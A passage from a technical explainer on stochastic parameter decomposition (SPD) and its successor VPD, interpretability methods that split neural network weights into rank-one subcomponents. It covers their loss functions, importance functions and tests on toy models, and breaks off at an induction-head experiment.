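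Hadad and colleagues similarly replace the single baseline with a range. Their circuits must keep the output within a set tolerance for every combination of activations that the excluded parts can produce on a continuous region of inputs. They check this with a neural network verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output. When they applied this test to circuits found by zero or mean ablation in four small image models, between 33% and 63% passed, depending on the dataset and the baseline. Circuits found with the verifier all passed and were about the same size as those found by ablation.

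The search took less than a second with a fixed baseline and about 3 to 90 minutes with the verifier. Hadad and colleagues say that current verifiers remain limited on state-of-the-art models, so sampling is still the practical choice for language models, although it doesn't provide the verifier's guarantee.

### Average contribution is a different question

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's reward among its members, also test many combinations of parts. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, apply them to the neurons and filters of image networks. Let $V(S)$ be the network's performance when only the parts in $S$ work normally and the others are held at their mean output. With $n$ parts in total, part $i$ receives

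$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where $N$ is the set of all parts. This is the average change in performance from adding part $i$, with every size of subset given equal weight. The exact calculation needs exponentially many subsets, so Ghorbani and Zou also estimate it by random sampling.

The values are good at finding the parts that performance depends on most. In Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, removing the ten filters with the highest values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty reduced it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. A graded ranking also helps when there is room for only a few neurons, which is how *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses it.

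An average can still miss the property that SPD tests. If performance is minus the squared error, the cancelling pair from earlier has performance 0 with both pieces or neither, and −1 with only one. Adding the first piece to an empty network lowers performance by 1, and adding it when the second is already there raises it by 1, so its Shapley value is 0, as is the second piece's. SPD's requirement gives both an importance close to 1, because neither can be removed while the other stays. Ghorbani and Zou use such a pair to show that their formula takes interactions into account, and it does include every case, but the opposite effects cancel in the average.

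*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) uses the network's whole output as $V$ instead of a performance score. With that choice, the two pieces get +1 and −1. These values describe the pieces' effects better than two zeros, but we still can't tell from them how far we can scale each piece down.

The methods also differ on the redundant pair discussed earlier, two pieces that each add 1 to a total capped at 1. Shapley values give each piece ½, whereas under SPD, importances of 1 and 0 would work just as well as ½ and ½. An SPD importance limits how far a piece can be ablated and doesn't measure the piece's share of the credit.

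The two methods also sample different combinations. *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* (2019) draws this contrast between Shapley values and dropout, a training technique that switches off each input independently with a fixed probability. Dropout mostly produces subsets near the expected size. If it keeps each of 100 inputs with probability ½, between 40 and 60 remain in about 96% of draws. Sampling for Shapley values instead puts the parts in random order and takes those that come before a given part. With 101 parts, this gives a subset of 40 to 60 parts only about 21% of the time.

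Similarly, the average of SPD's independent masks varies little between draws. With 1,000 subcomponents of importance 0, the average mask lies between 0.47 and 0.53 in about 99.9% of draws. Training therefore keeps the unimportant subcomponents at about half strength overall, and almost never removes nearly all of them, or removes one chosen half while keeping the other.

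## How are the importance values learned?

SPD learns the subcomponents and the importance function together by gradient descent. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the slope of a loss with respect to every trainable number and moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The importance function's predictions are meaningless at first, but they improve because masks based on bad predictions give bad outputs, which raise the loss.

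### One training step

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues give an algorithm that works roughly like this:

1. Run the target model on a batch of inputs. Keep its outputs and the activation vector $a$ that enters each weight matrix.
2. Compute each subcomponent's reading $V_c^\top a$ and pass it through the importance function to get $g_c$.
3. Draw a random source $r_c$ for each subcomponent and compute the mask $m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)r_c$.
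4. Run the network with the masked subcomponents in place of the original weights, and measure how far its output is from the target model's.
5. Do the same for each matrix separately, leaving the other matrices unmasked.
6. Add up the losses, compute their gradients, and update the read vectors, the write vectors and the importance function.

The importances come from the unmasked target model, so they don't depend on which masks SPD happens to draw. The total loss is

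$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPD}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic-recon}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic-recon-layerwise}}+\beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance-minimality}}$$

The faithfulness loss keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. The two reconstruction losses come from steps 4 and 5, and the last term is a penalty on the importances. For the pentagon model, Bushnaq and colleagues set $\beta_1=\beta_2=1$ and $\beta_3=0.003$.

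VPD follows the same outline with some changes, including a second set of masks optimised to do as much damage as possible. Training starts with a 400-step warm-up that only fits the subcomponents to the weights, followed by 400,000 steps of main training.

### Getting a gradient through a random mask

To update the importance function, we need the slope of the loss with respect to $g$. If a program simply drew a number between $g$ and 1, there would be no slope to compute, because a random draw isn't a formula in $g$. Writing the mask as $g+(1-g)r$ puts all the randomness in $r$, which doesn't depend on $g$. For any given $r$, the mask is then an ordinary function of $g$:

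$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial g}=1-r$$

For example, an importance $g$ of 0.2 and a source of 0.5 give a mask of 0.6. Suppose the slope of the loss with respect to this mask is −3, so a larger mask would reduce the loss. The slope with respect to $g$ is then $-3\times0.5=-1.5$, and the update raises $g$. If the source were 0.9 instead, the slope with respect to $g$ would be only $-3\times0.1=-0.3$, because the importance has little influence on the mask when the source is high. Bushnaq and colleagues take this reparametrisation trick from Kingma and Welling's *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013).

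Reconstruction alone would push every importance up to 1. In the earlier simplified case where contributions add up, a single subcomponent with contribution $z$ has an expected squared error of $\tfrac13(1-g)^2z^2$. The slope with respect to $g$ is

$$-\tfrac23(1-g)z^2$$

which is never positive, so a higher importance never increases the expected error. If all importances are 1, all masks are 1 too, and the masked network is just the sum of the subcomponents. The reconstruction losses are then as low as they can be, but we have learned nothing about which subcomponents matter.

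### The penalty on importance

SPD therefore adds the importance-minimality loss, which penalises every importance above 0:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance-minimality}}=\sum_l\sum_c|g^l_c(x)|^p,\qquad p>0$$

In the example with one contribution, suppose $z=1$, $p=1$ and the coefficient is 0.003. The penalty pulls $g$ down with a constant slope of 0.003, while the reconstruction loss pulls it up with a slope of $\tfrac23(1-g)$. They balance at $g=0.9955$. If $z=0$, only the penalty acts, and $g$ falls to 0. The coefficient and $p$ determine which small nonzero contributions count as important.

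The penalty is computed only from the importances, but it also affects the subcomponents. Lower importances give the masks wider ranges, so training favours read and write vectors that keep the reconstruction loss low across those ranges. For the two-by-two matrix from earlier, with only $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ as inputs, the penalty is about 2 for the diagonal split and about 1 for the column split.

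Someone still has to choose $\beta_3$, but Bushnaq and colleagues found the results much less sensitive to it than to APD's $k$. Unlike $k$, it doesn't fix the number of pieces in advance. For VPD, however, they list the same coefficient among the most sensitive settings. Too high a value makes the decomposition collapse and reconstruct the output poorly, while too low a value leaves too many subcomponents important at once.

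Training also needs a starting number of subcomponents. The penalty leaves the spare ones with almost no importance on any input, so starting with too many does little harm. The VPD paper recommends staying within about a factor of two of the true number, but its own language-model run started with 38,912 subcomponents, about four times the 9,972 still in use at the end.

The exponent $p$ can be larger than 1 in SPD, but this would cause trouble in sparse dictionary learning, a family of methods that describe activations as sums of a few learned directions. Those methods could split a direction with strength 1 into two copies with strength 0.5 each. With $p=2$, the penalty would fall from 1 to $0.25+0.25=0.5$, so training would reward pointless copies. In SPD, if a needed subcomponent is split in half, both halves are still needed. Each has an importance of about 1, so splitting raises the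 penalty from about 1 to about 2.

With a small $p$, the penalty comes closer to counting the important subcomponents. An importance of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the penalty at $p=2$ but 0.76 at $p=0.4$, nearly as much as an importance of 1. But optimisation is easier with a larger $p$, so VPD starts at $p=2$ and lowers it steadily to 0.4 over the whole run.

### When one piece does two jobs

The importance-minimality loss can't always separate mechanisms that happen to fit in one rank-one matrix. Suppose mechanisms A and B read different directions but write the same vector. Their sum is still rank-one:

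$$UV_A^\top+UV_B^\top=U(V_A+V_B)^\top$$

Suppose the network needs A on 10% of token positions and B on a different 10%. As separate subcomponents, each has an average importance of 0.1. Merged into one, they have an average importance of 0.2. The total is the same, so the penalty doesn't favor separating them. If the network sometimes needed A and B together, merging them would lower the penalty, because the merged subcomponent would count once at those positions instead of twice.

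Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a construction called ping pong superposition, in which layers of width 21 implement 64 rank-one circuits, only one of which is used at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that start or end at exactly the same neurons, so the eight circuits in a group can add up to a single rank-one matrix. Importance minimality alone would allow eight subcomponents instead of 64.

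VPD therefore adds the frequency-minimality loss. Let $s_c$ be the sum of $|g_c|^p$ over all positions in a batch, which is roughly the number of positions where subcomponent $c$ is important. For a batch of $B$ texts with $T$ tokens each,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency-minimality}}=\frac{1}{BT}\sum_l\sum_c s^l_c\log_2(1+s^l_c)$$

This penalty more than doubles when $s_c$ doubles. VPD's batches contain 64 texts of 512 tokens, or 32,768 positions. The merged subcomponent, important on 20% of them, has a frequency penalty of about 2.54. The separate versions have about 1.17 each, or 2.34 in total, so splitting the merged subcomponent now lowers the total penalty.

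VPD gives the frequency loss half the coefficient of the importance-minimality loss ($10^{-4}$ compared with $2\times10^{-4}$), but by the formula, the frequency loss is the larger term for any subcomponent that is important on more than three positions in a batch. For the merged subcomponent, it is about six times as large. Most of the pressure on frequently used subcomponents therefore comes from the frequency loss, which fits Bushnaq and colleagues' advice that raising its coefficient may require lowering the importance-minimality coefficient.

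The formula also depends on batch size. Doubling the batch adds about 1 to each logarithm, which has almost the same effect as raising the importance-minimality coefficient from $2\times10^{-4}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$. Someone who copied VPD's coefficients but used a much larger batch would get a stronger penalty.

Bushnaq and colleagues chose the logarithm largely by trial and error, but they also give an argument from description length. Suppose we store each subcomponent with a limited number of bits. Rounding it does a little damage at every position where the subcomponent matters, so a frequently used subcomponent has to be more precise to keep the total damage below a fixed limit. If the damage grows as the $n$th power of the rounding error, the required number of bits is

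$$b_c>\frac1n\log_2(s_c)+\text{constant}$$

Describing a subcomponent each time it is important then takes about $s_c\log_2(s_c)$ bits over the batch, apart from constant factors and a term that importance minimality can absorb.

They aren't confident that this is the best penalty, and it could favour splitting one mechanism into several subcomponents. For example, a single mechanism might act on all verbs, while past-tense and present-tense verbs have activations in different enough directions for separate read vectors. Two specialised subcomponents would then reconstruct the output as well as a single one, with a lower frequency penalty.

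Neither penalty helps much to separate mechanisms that the network needs at every position. If two such mechanisms share a matrix, the penalties are about the same for any split into two subcomponents, so they do little to steer training toward a particular split. In a discussion of the VPD paper, a co-author accepts that the method would have trouble separating many circuits that are all used at every position. He expects the problem to be much more manageable if the circuits are sometimes idle, unless they are always idle together.

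### Gradients at 0 and 1

The importance function's last step turns an unrestricted number into an importance between 0 and 1. SPD and VPD use a hard sigmoid, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. The ordinary smooth sigmoid is unsuitable because it approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them.

A hard sigmoid is flat outside its middle range, so its gradient there is zero. If the value passed to the sigmoid is −0.3, the importance is 0, and no gradient can raise it even if the reconstruction error shows that the subcomponent was needed on this input. Similarly, if the value is 1.3, the importance is 1, and the penalty can't lower it.

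Bushnaq and colleagues solved this in SPD with two leaky versions, each with a slope of 0.01 in place of one flat part. The version for the masks leaks below 0, so the reconstruction losses can bring a subcomponent back. The version for the penalty leaks above 1, so the penalty can still reduce very high values. If the two were swapped, a mask could rise above 1 and make an important subcomponent too strong, and the penalty would allow negative importances, which would remove the incentive to bring importances to 0.

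In SPD, the leak below 0 let masks become slightly negative. An input of −2 to the sigmoid gave an importance of −0.02, so the lowest permitted mask was also −0.02. Bushnaq and colleagues thought this was safe, because a subcomponent that has no effect should usually still have none when its mask is slightly negative.

Negative masks later turned out to make training unstable. The SPD paper had shown subcomponents splitting into spurious extra pieces when the importance-minimality coefficient was too high. In their 2026 post about VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the splitting to a mathematical bug in the leaky sigmoid. It largely disappeared when they removed the negative masks.

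When the number before the sigmoid is below 0, VPD keeps the importance at exactly 0 in the forward pass but uses a slope of 0.01 in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. This is called a straight-through estimator. VPD applies it only when a higher importance would reduce the loss, because gradients in the other direction could push the number further below 0 without changing the mask.

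### One matrix, some matrices or all of them

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that adding the layerwise loss, which masks one matrix at a time, shouldn't substantially change which decomposition is best. If the subcomponents add up to the original weights, leaving a matrix unmasked is the same as setting all its sources to 1, which the definition of importance already allows.

For a model with 24 matrices, SPD's two losses would need 25 masked forward passes per step. Masking a random subset of the matrices at each token position, as VPD does, needs only one. The subsets contain 12.5 matrices on average if every size from 1 to 24 is equally likely.

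Bushnaq and colleagues count single matrices as a special case of these subsets, which is true of each position separately. But each position has its own selection, so the positions in a 512-token text almost never all have the same single matrix masked. Attention carries errors from earlier positions to later ones, so the training signal for one matrix still contains noise from others.

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs Smith use a similar loss in their two-sentence decomposition of GPT-2 small to stop unused subcomponents from taking on new computation. Masking a random subset of the matrices each time forces the subcomponents to work alongside the original weights, which keeps the decomposed model from relying on any subcomponent being consistently important.

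Christensen and Riggs Smith also add a loss computed with each mask set exactly to its importance value, because it is less noisy and helps training converge. Bushnaq and colleagues don't train on this loss in VPD and use it only for monitoring. They report that training on it makes almost perfect reconstruction with these masks trivial, but doesn't show that the decomposition captures more of the target model. This objection is weaker for Christensen and Riggs Smith, who also train on random masks, but a low value of the extra loss is still poor evidence of a good decomposition.

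### What the importance function reads

SPD gives each subcomponent its own tiny network, whose only input is the subcomponent's reading $h_c=V_c^\top a$:

$$g_c=\sigma_H\big(w_{\text{out}}\cdot\mathrm{GELU}(w_{\text{in}}h_c+b_{\text{in}})+b_{\text{out}}\big)$$

Here $\sigma_H$ is the hard sigmoid and GELU is a smooth version of the ReLU. In most of SPD's toy experiments the hidden layer had 16 neurons, so each network had 49 trainable numbers. Each network learns a curve from one number to another, such as one that gives 0 for a reading of 0 and 1 for readings above some level.

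SPD's network can't assign the right importance when a piece has the same reading on two inputs but is important on only one of them. Suppose only feature 1 of the pentagon model is on, at strength 0.3. The bias of −0.31 brings the first output to 0, so piece 1 of the first matrix is unimportant. If feature 2 is also on, at strength 1, it adds 0.31 to the first output, which becomes 0.30. Removing piece 1 would then bring the output back to 0, so the piece is important. Its reading is 0.3 in both cases, so SPD's network has to give it the same importance.

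Bushnaq and colleagues expected more complex models to need a more expressive function. They suggested giving it the readings of all subcomponents, or activations from other layers, since later layers can determine whether a subcomponent matters. Without this information, the function might assign high importance to some subcomponents when the network doesn't need them.

Text adds a problem of its own. Christensen and Riggs Smith give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". When the model reaches "manager", the second "bank" is probably more important than the first. But if both enter a matrix with the same activation vector, a network that looks at one position at a time has to give them the same importance. (In models that add position information to the activations from the start, the two vectors differ slightly.)

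Christensen and Riggs Smith's version adds a small attention network with one layer and one head before the importance networks. It gathers information from across tokens, and each subcomponent's network receives the result along with the token's own activations. The attention network also learns to use the tokens' positions, so it can treat the two "banks" differently. They list the extra computation as a limitation.

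VPD replaces the separate networks with one shared transformer, the type of network that most language models use. The web version of the VPD paper from Goodfire mentions several simpler designs that the team used in earlier versions, including one where all subcomponents shared a single network without attention. The final design works as follows:

- At each token position, it takes the activation vectors that enter the 24 matrices, rescales each to a standard size and joins them into a list of 27,648 numbers.
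- A linear map compresses this list to 2,048 numbers.
- Eight transformer layers process the result and exchange information between positions.
- A second linear map produces 38,912 numbers per position, one for each subcomponent, and the hard sigmoid turns them into importances.

The importance function's attention works in both directions, so the importance of a subcomponent at one token can depend on later tokens. The target model can't use later tokens, but the importance function needs them because a subcomponent may affect the output only at a later token.

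### An importance function larger than the target model

Each of the eight layers has about 16.8 million weights for attention and 33.6 million for the feedforward part. The layers total about 403 million weights, compared with 67 million in the whole target model. The two linear maps add 57 million and 80 million, for a total of about 539 million. All 38,912 subcomponents contain only about 121 million numbers.

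Learning the importance values takes a lot of computation. Training a network takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the target model on 52 billion tokens, and VPD's 400,000 steps cover about 13 billion, a quarter as many. But the importance function has eight times as many weights as the target model, so training it took about twice as much computation as the target model's original training. The masked forward passes add to this.

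Bushnaq and colleagues expect that larger target models will need larger importance functions. They usually make the function wider than the target model and between half and twice as deep. VPD's function is twice as deep and about 2.7 times as wide, so its layers have about 14 times as many weights as the target's. At the same proportions, a target model with 7 billion weights in its layers would need an importance function with about 100 billion. Making the function half as deep as the target instead would reduce this to about 25 billion. Bushnaq and colleagues have not tested these settings thoroughly, so functions much smaller than these might be enough.

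The importance function's size also raises the question of whether it does some of the computation attributed to the target model. In sparse dictionary learning, researchers worry about using very powerful networks to detect features, because such a network might compute a property that the target model never represented. Bushnaq and colleagues are less concerned about this for SPD and say that SPD should work with any method of predicting importance. The importance function only determines how far each subcomponent can be scaled down, and doesn't produce any activations for the masked network.

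VPD's importance function could still pass on an answer through its choice of subcomponents. A bad decomposition could have one subcomponent for each of the 50,277 possible next tokens, each pushing the output towards its own token on every input. The importance function reads the last layer's activations, so it could work out which token the target model is about to predict and give only that token's subcomponent an importance of 1. As with the lookup table, the output would look right if the masks were equal to the importances. Random masks prevent this, however powerful the importance function is, because they would leave the other 50,276 subcomponents partly on and make the output wrong.

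Random masking is much better at exposing importances that are too low than ones that are too high. If the function wrongly gives a needed subcomponent an importance of 0, random masks will usually damage the output. If it gives an unneeded subcomponent an importance of 1, the output stays correct and only the penalty pushes the value down. The penalty can't fix this if the function can't distinguish the inputs that need the subcomponent from those that don't, as with the two pentagon inputs. The number of important subcomponents may therefore be too high because the function isn't good enough. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect a more sophisticated design than VPD's transformer would give more accurate predictions.

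## Does the method find the right pieces in small networks whose workings are known?

In a small enough network, researchers can sometimes work out the right decomposition in advance and compare it with a method's result. Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD on seven such networks and report that it seems to recover the known mechanisms in all of them, up to a small error. The strength of this evidence depends on how well researchers knew the right answer beforehand, which varies a lot between the networks.

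### Superposition models

The pentagon model has the least controversial correct answer, which is one piece for each column of $W$. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed this model and a larger version that represents 40 features in ten dimensions. Each feature was on in 5% of inputs, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

They matched each column of the target's $W$ with the piece whose corresponding column points in the most similar direction, then computed two measures. The first is the average cosine similarity of these matches, which is 1 if every direction is right. The second is the norm ratio, the length of the piece's column divided by the length of the target's, which is below 1 if the piece is too weak. Braun and colleagues had used the same measures for APD.

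| Target model | SPD cosine | SPD norm ratio | APD cosine | APD norm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 1.000 | 1.010 | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, with identity | 1.000 | 0.992 | – | – |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, with identity | 1.000 | 1.031 | – | – |

For the pentagon, SPD started with 20 subcomponents. Five learned one column each, and the other 15 ended up with almost no weight.

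APD already had the directions nearly right, so SPD mainly improves the lengths. APD's pieces were about 11% too short in the small model and 6.5% too short in the large one. Braun and colleagues suspected that the penalty on singular values conflicted with the reconstruction loss, and that each piece was also learning small amounts of other features' columns. SPD penalises only the importances, so making a piece's weights smaller doesn't lower the penalty.

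To use APD on the pentagon, Braun and colleagues also had to compute the attributions from the decomposed network instead of the target model, a change that didn't help in their other experiments. SPD took less tuning and gave the same result with different random seeds.

Neither measure shows whether a piece also reads features other than its own. All the columns of a rank-one matrix point along its write vector, so a piece that wrote $w_1$ for both feature 1 and feature 2 would still match column 1 perfectly. The other pieces would then have to cancel the extra output on feature 2, which is possible in a pentagon because its five columns are linearly dependent. But random masks penalise such cancellation, and in the plots that Bushnaq and colleagues show, each piece contains just one column.

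### Do the pieces keep splitting?

Sparse dictionary learning suffers from feature splitting, which means that larger dictionaries find finer features. For a layer that only applies a linear map, there is no obvious dictionary size at which to stop, since more directions always allow a more specialised description of each input. Braun and colleagues claimed that parameter decomposition avoids this problem because its pieces must add up to the original weights.

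The models with an identity matrix between $W$ and $W^\top$ test this claim. Almost every input should need the whole identity matrix, so the matrix should split into only as many pieces as its rank. The small model should therefore have $5+2=7$ pieces (not counting $W^\top$, which shares its weights with $W$), and the large one should have $40+10=50$. SPD found exactly these numbers of pieces and left its spare subcomponents with almost no weight. APD failed to find the right pieces in these models.

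The directions of the identity's pieces don't mean anything individually. Any two rank-one matrices that add up to the two-by-two identity would do equally well, because the network needs both of them anyway. SPD has found that the matrix is a single mechanism that treats all five features alike. Splitting it into one piece per feature would describe the data passing through the matrix more than the matrix itself.

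The result is good evidence against unlimited splitting in a linear map. But before a nonlinearity, a mechanism used for many similar inputs could still split into more specialised pieces without changing the output.

### More functions than neurons

The pentagon stores more features than it has dimensions. Braun and colleagues designed another model, the toy model of compressed computation, to test whether a decomposition could also separate computations that outnumber the neurons. The model receives 100 inputs between −1 and 1, each active with probability 0.01, and must output $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each one.

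A fixed random matrix $W_E$ turns the 100 inputs into a vector of 1,000 numbers, the residual stream. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads from this vector through $W_{\text{in}}$ and adds its result back through $W_{\text{out}}$. Then $W_E^\top$ turns the 1,000 numbers into 100 outputs. Because the layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, the $x_i$ part reaches the output without the neurons, which only have to compute the ReLU part.

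The naive solution is to give 50 of the functions one neuron each and ignore the rest. The trained model had a lower loss than this, and it seemed to use several neurons for every function. To see which neurons a function uses, Braun and colleagues multiplied how strongly each neuron $n$ reads feature $i$ by how strongly it writes to output $i$:

$$\text{contribution}_n(i)=(W_{\text{in}}W_E)_{n,i}\,(W_E^\top W_{\text{out}})_{i,n}$$

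Bushnaq and colleagues expected $W_{\text{in}}$ to have one piece per function, with each piece connected to many neurons. They didn't know whether $W_{\text{out}}$ would contain a separate mechanism for each function or be one mechanism that passes on the output of the whole layer, like the identity matrix.

SPD split $W_{\text{in}}$ into 100 subcomponents. When one feature was on at strength 0.75, only the subcomponent for that feature was important, and its neuron contributions closely matched the target model's. SPD split $W_{\text{out}}$ into 50 subcomponents, many of which were important even when only one feature was on. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 as parts of a single rank-50 component.

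The count of 50 for $W_{\text{out}}$ is more informative than the count of 100 for $W_{\text{in}}$, because the run started with 100 subcomponents per matrix. SPD couldn't have split $W_{\text{in}}$ into more than 100 pieces, but it left 50 of the subcomponents for $W_{\text{out}}$ unused.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) gives some further support for the input pieces. It uses a variant of the method in which the user chooses a narrow set of inputs and decomposes only what the network needs for them. In a run on features 5, 10 and 15 of the same model, the variant recovered exactly the three corresponding input mechanisms, which did not activate on other inputs. The run took about 500 training steps, compared with about 2,500 for the full decomposition.

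### Why SPD and APD disagree about the output matrix

APD had also found one input piece per feature, but it split $W_{\text{out}}$ into 100 pieces, roughly one per feature. Bushnaq and colleagues, all three of whom co-wrote the APD paper, now think this split was a mistake caused by a badly chosen $k$, the average number of components that APD uses per input.

With $k=1.28$, an output component that is always on would take one slot on every input. That would leave 0.28 slots for the input pieces, though an average input has one active feature. APD could therefore hardly have found a single output component even if there was one. This is a good reason to distrust APD's answer, but it doesn't show that SPD's answer is right.

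Bushnaq and colleagues also say that SPD separates the pieces more cleanly than APD. Braun and colleagues had tested APD's components by removing half of them at random while keeping those for the active features. The error usually stayed small, but in some runs it was much larger because some components also did part of the computation for a second feature. SPD's masks don't have this problem, and its neuron contributions are closer to the target's. Bushnaq and colleagues add that their result seems to fit a then-unpublished mathematical framework for computation in superposition.

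A geometric argument also supports SPD's answer. The neurons' activations have only 50 dimensions. Suppose we split a 50-by-50 identity matrix into 100 rank-one pieces, one for each function's activation pattern, and each piece writes along its own pattern. The diagonal of the identity adds up to 50, so the pieces must on average pass on exactly half of their own pattern. The other half has to come from the other pieces, as in the earlier five-piece split of the pentagon's identity matrix. The same holds for $W_{\text{out}}$ if it only carries the layer's activations to the output. SPD's answer still depends on the settings, because with too strong an importance penalty it also splits $W_{\text{out}}$ into roughly one piece per feature.

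Nobody had established the single output component beforehand, and the main evidence for it is SPD's own decomposition, so it still doesn't count as a known answer that SPD recovered.

### The same task over two and three layers

A mechanism in a real network may span several layers. To imitate this, Braun and colleagues split the 50 neurons into two layers of 25. Bushnaq and colleagues added a model with 102 features and three layers of 17 neurons.

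In the two-layer model, SPD found 100 input mechanisms, each using neurons in both layers, and 50 output subcomponents that were all important together. In the three-layer model, it found 102 input mechanisms and 51 output subcomponents. These runs started with 400 and 500 subcomponents per matrix, so SPD could have found many more pieces than it did. They are therefore better evidence for the number of input pieces than the one-layer run.

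APD's results on two layers were worse than on one, with more components that handled two features, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that it struggled with anything deeper. SPD's results had problems of their own:

- They depended on the random seed in both models, possibly because of unlucky starting values. Bushnaq and colleagues don't say how often a run failed.
- In the two-layer model, the neuron contributions of the subcomponents were systematically a little larger than the target's. The one- and three-layer models show no such skew. Bushnaq and colleagues don't understand where it comes from and suggest that the settings may have been poor.
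- In the three-layer model, many importances were slightly above 0 when they should have been 0. The run log that accompanies the paper, *SPD paper report*, describes the subcomponents concerned as having little influence on the masked forward pass. Counting every importance above 0 would still make the decomposition look less sparse than it is, and later versions of the code use a higher threshold, such as 0.1.

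SPD also didn't group the subcomponents into cross-layer mechanisms by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues could see which ones belonged together because they knew the features. The experiments show that SPD found the right subcomponents, but they don't test a way of grouping them when the true mechanisms are unknown.

### Does the compressed-computation model compute 100 functions?

The expected answer for these models was based on the assumption that the network computes all 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) argue that it probably doesn't. They first posted the argument in 2025, and the SPD paper refers to it in a footnote.

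The problem is in the residual stream. The random directions in $W_E$ aren't quite perpendicular, so when $W_E^\top$ reads the inputs back out, each one picks up a little of the others. The residual stream delivers $W_E^\top W_E\,x$ instead of $x$, and the neurons have to make up the difference. Their real target is

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx,\qquad M=I-W_E^\top W_E$$

The diagonal of $M$ is zero, and its other entries are random numbers with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.03$.

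One would expect this extra term to make the task harder, but it makes it easier. The smallest case has two features, one neuron, and an $M$ whose two off-diagonal entries both equal $m$. Suppose exactly one feature is on, at 1 or −1. For the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ the targets are $(1,m)$ and $(m,1)$. A neuron that reads $x_1+x_2$ and writes $\tfrac{1+m}{2}$ to both outputs has a squared error of $\tfrac12(1-m)^2$ on each. On the negative inputs the neuron is off and the error is $m^2$. The average over all four inputs is

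$$\tfrac14(1-m)^2+\tfrac12m^2$$

At $m=0$ this is 0.25, the same as for a neuron that computes one function and ignores the other. It falls to 0.18 at $m=0.2$, reaches its minimum at $m=\tfrac13$, and then rises. The neuron responds to both features in the same way, and it does better than the naive solution only because the mixing has made the two targets more similar.

Bhagat and colleagues found the same pattern in the full model. The naive solution has a loss of 0 on half of the features and $\tfrac16$ on the others, or 0.0833 on average. With $M$ set to zero, the trained model no longer beat the naive solution on sparse inputs. As they increased the size of the random entries in $M$ from zero, the loss fell steadily at first and was lowest at a standard deviation of about 0.03.

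The mixing might still have been useful only during training, by steering the network towards a solution it would not otherwise have reached. To check this, Bhagat and colleagues took a model trained with mixing and continued training it without mixing. The loss went straight back to the naive level. They also found that the neurons read and write mostly within the 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors of $M$ with positive eigenvalues, just as the neuron in the small example reads and writes along $(1,1)$. Weights they constructed from $M$ alone also beat the naive loss, but by less than the trained model did, so part of the trained model's solution remains unexplained.

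Braun and colleagues had suspected that the solution might rely on sparse inputs less than true computation in superposition should, so they gave the phenomenon its own name. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes from this that beating a baseline loss is not enough without checking the mechanism.

SPD could still have decomposed the model correctly, since its task is to describe whatever the weights do. But the 100 input pieces are now less impressive, because 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space are linearly independent, so each feature has a read vector that responds to it alone. $W_{\text{in}}$ can therefore be split into one piece per feature whatever the neurons do next, and a piece contributes nothing when its feature is off. The result confirms that SPD can find more pieces than the rank of the matrix (here 50), as it already had with the pentagon,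 but it is little evidence of whether SPD can separate 100 nonlinear functions that share 50 neurons.

### A better test

A later model may provide that test. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing. Trained on the usual squared error, the network learned only half of the functions. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well. The fourth power gives large errors much more weight, so leaving a function out entirely adds a lot to the loss. The naive solution's fourth-power loss was about 28 times the trained network's.

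Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out most of how the network does it. Each feature switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output matrix then detects which set is on. When they moved one feature's activations onto a second feature's neurons, the largest output was always the second feature's. A reconstruction of the network using these sets and only three adjustable numbers had a loss just 1.13 times the original's.

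This gives a much firmer answer to compare a decomposition against, especially for the disputed output matrix. When only one feature is on, all but five to seven neurons output zero, so splitting $W_{\text{out}}$ by neuron would need only five to seven pieces. If SPD instead returned 50 output pieces that are always important together, it would be missing real structure. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test APD and SPD on the model.

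### An induction head

All the networks so far process a single vector. Christensen and Riggs Smith tried SPD on a small transformer, which has to move information between tokens. Each input is a sequence of 64 tokens in which a special token $s$ appears twice, once at a random position and once at the end. The transformer has to predict the token $m$ that followed the first $s$. It has two attention layers with one head each, no other layers, and activation vectors of 16 numbers.

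The known way to solve this task is an induction head, a two-step circuit. In the first layer, $m$ attends to the $s$ before it, which gives $m$ the information that it follows an $s$. In the second layer, the final $s$ attends to $m$ because $m$ carries this information, and copies the identity of $m$. Besides its query and key matrices, each layer has a value matrix, which determines what a token receives from the tokens it attends to.

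The decomposition could use up to 100 subcomponents per matrix and used 16 in total. The table shows how many were important on average at the positions that matter.

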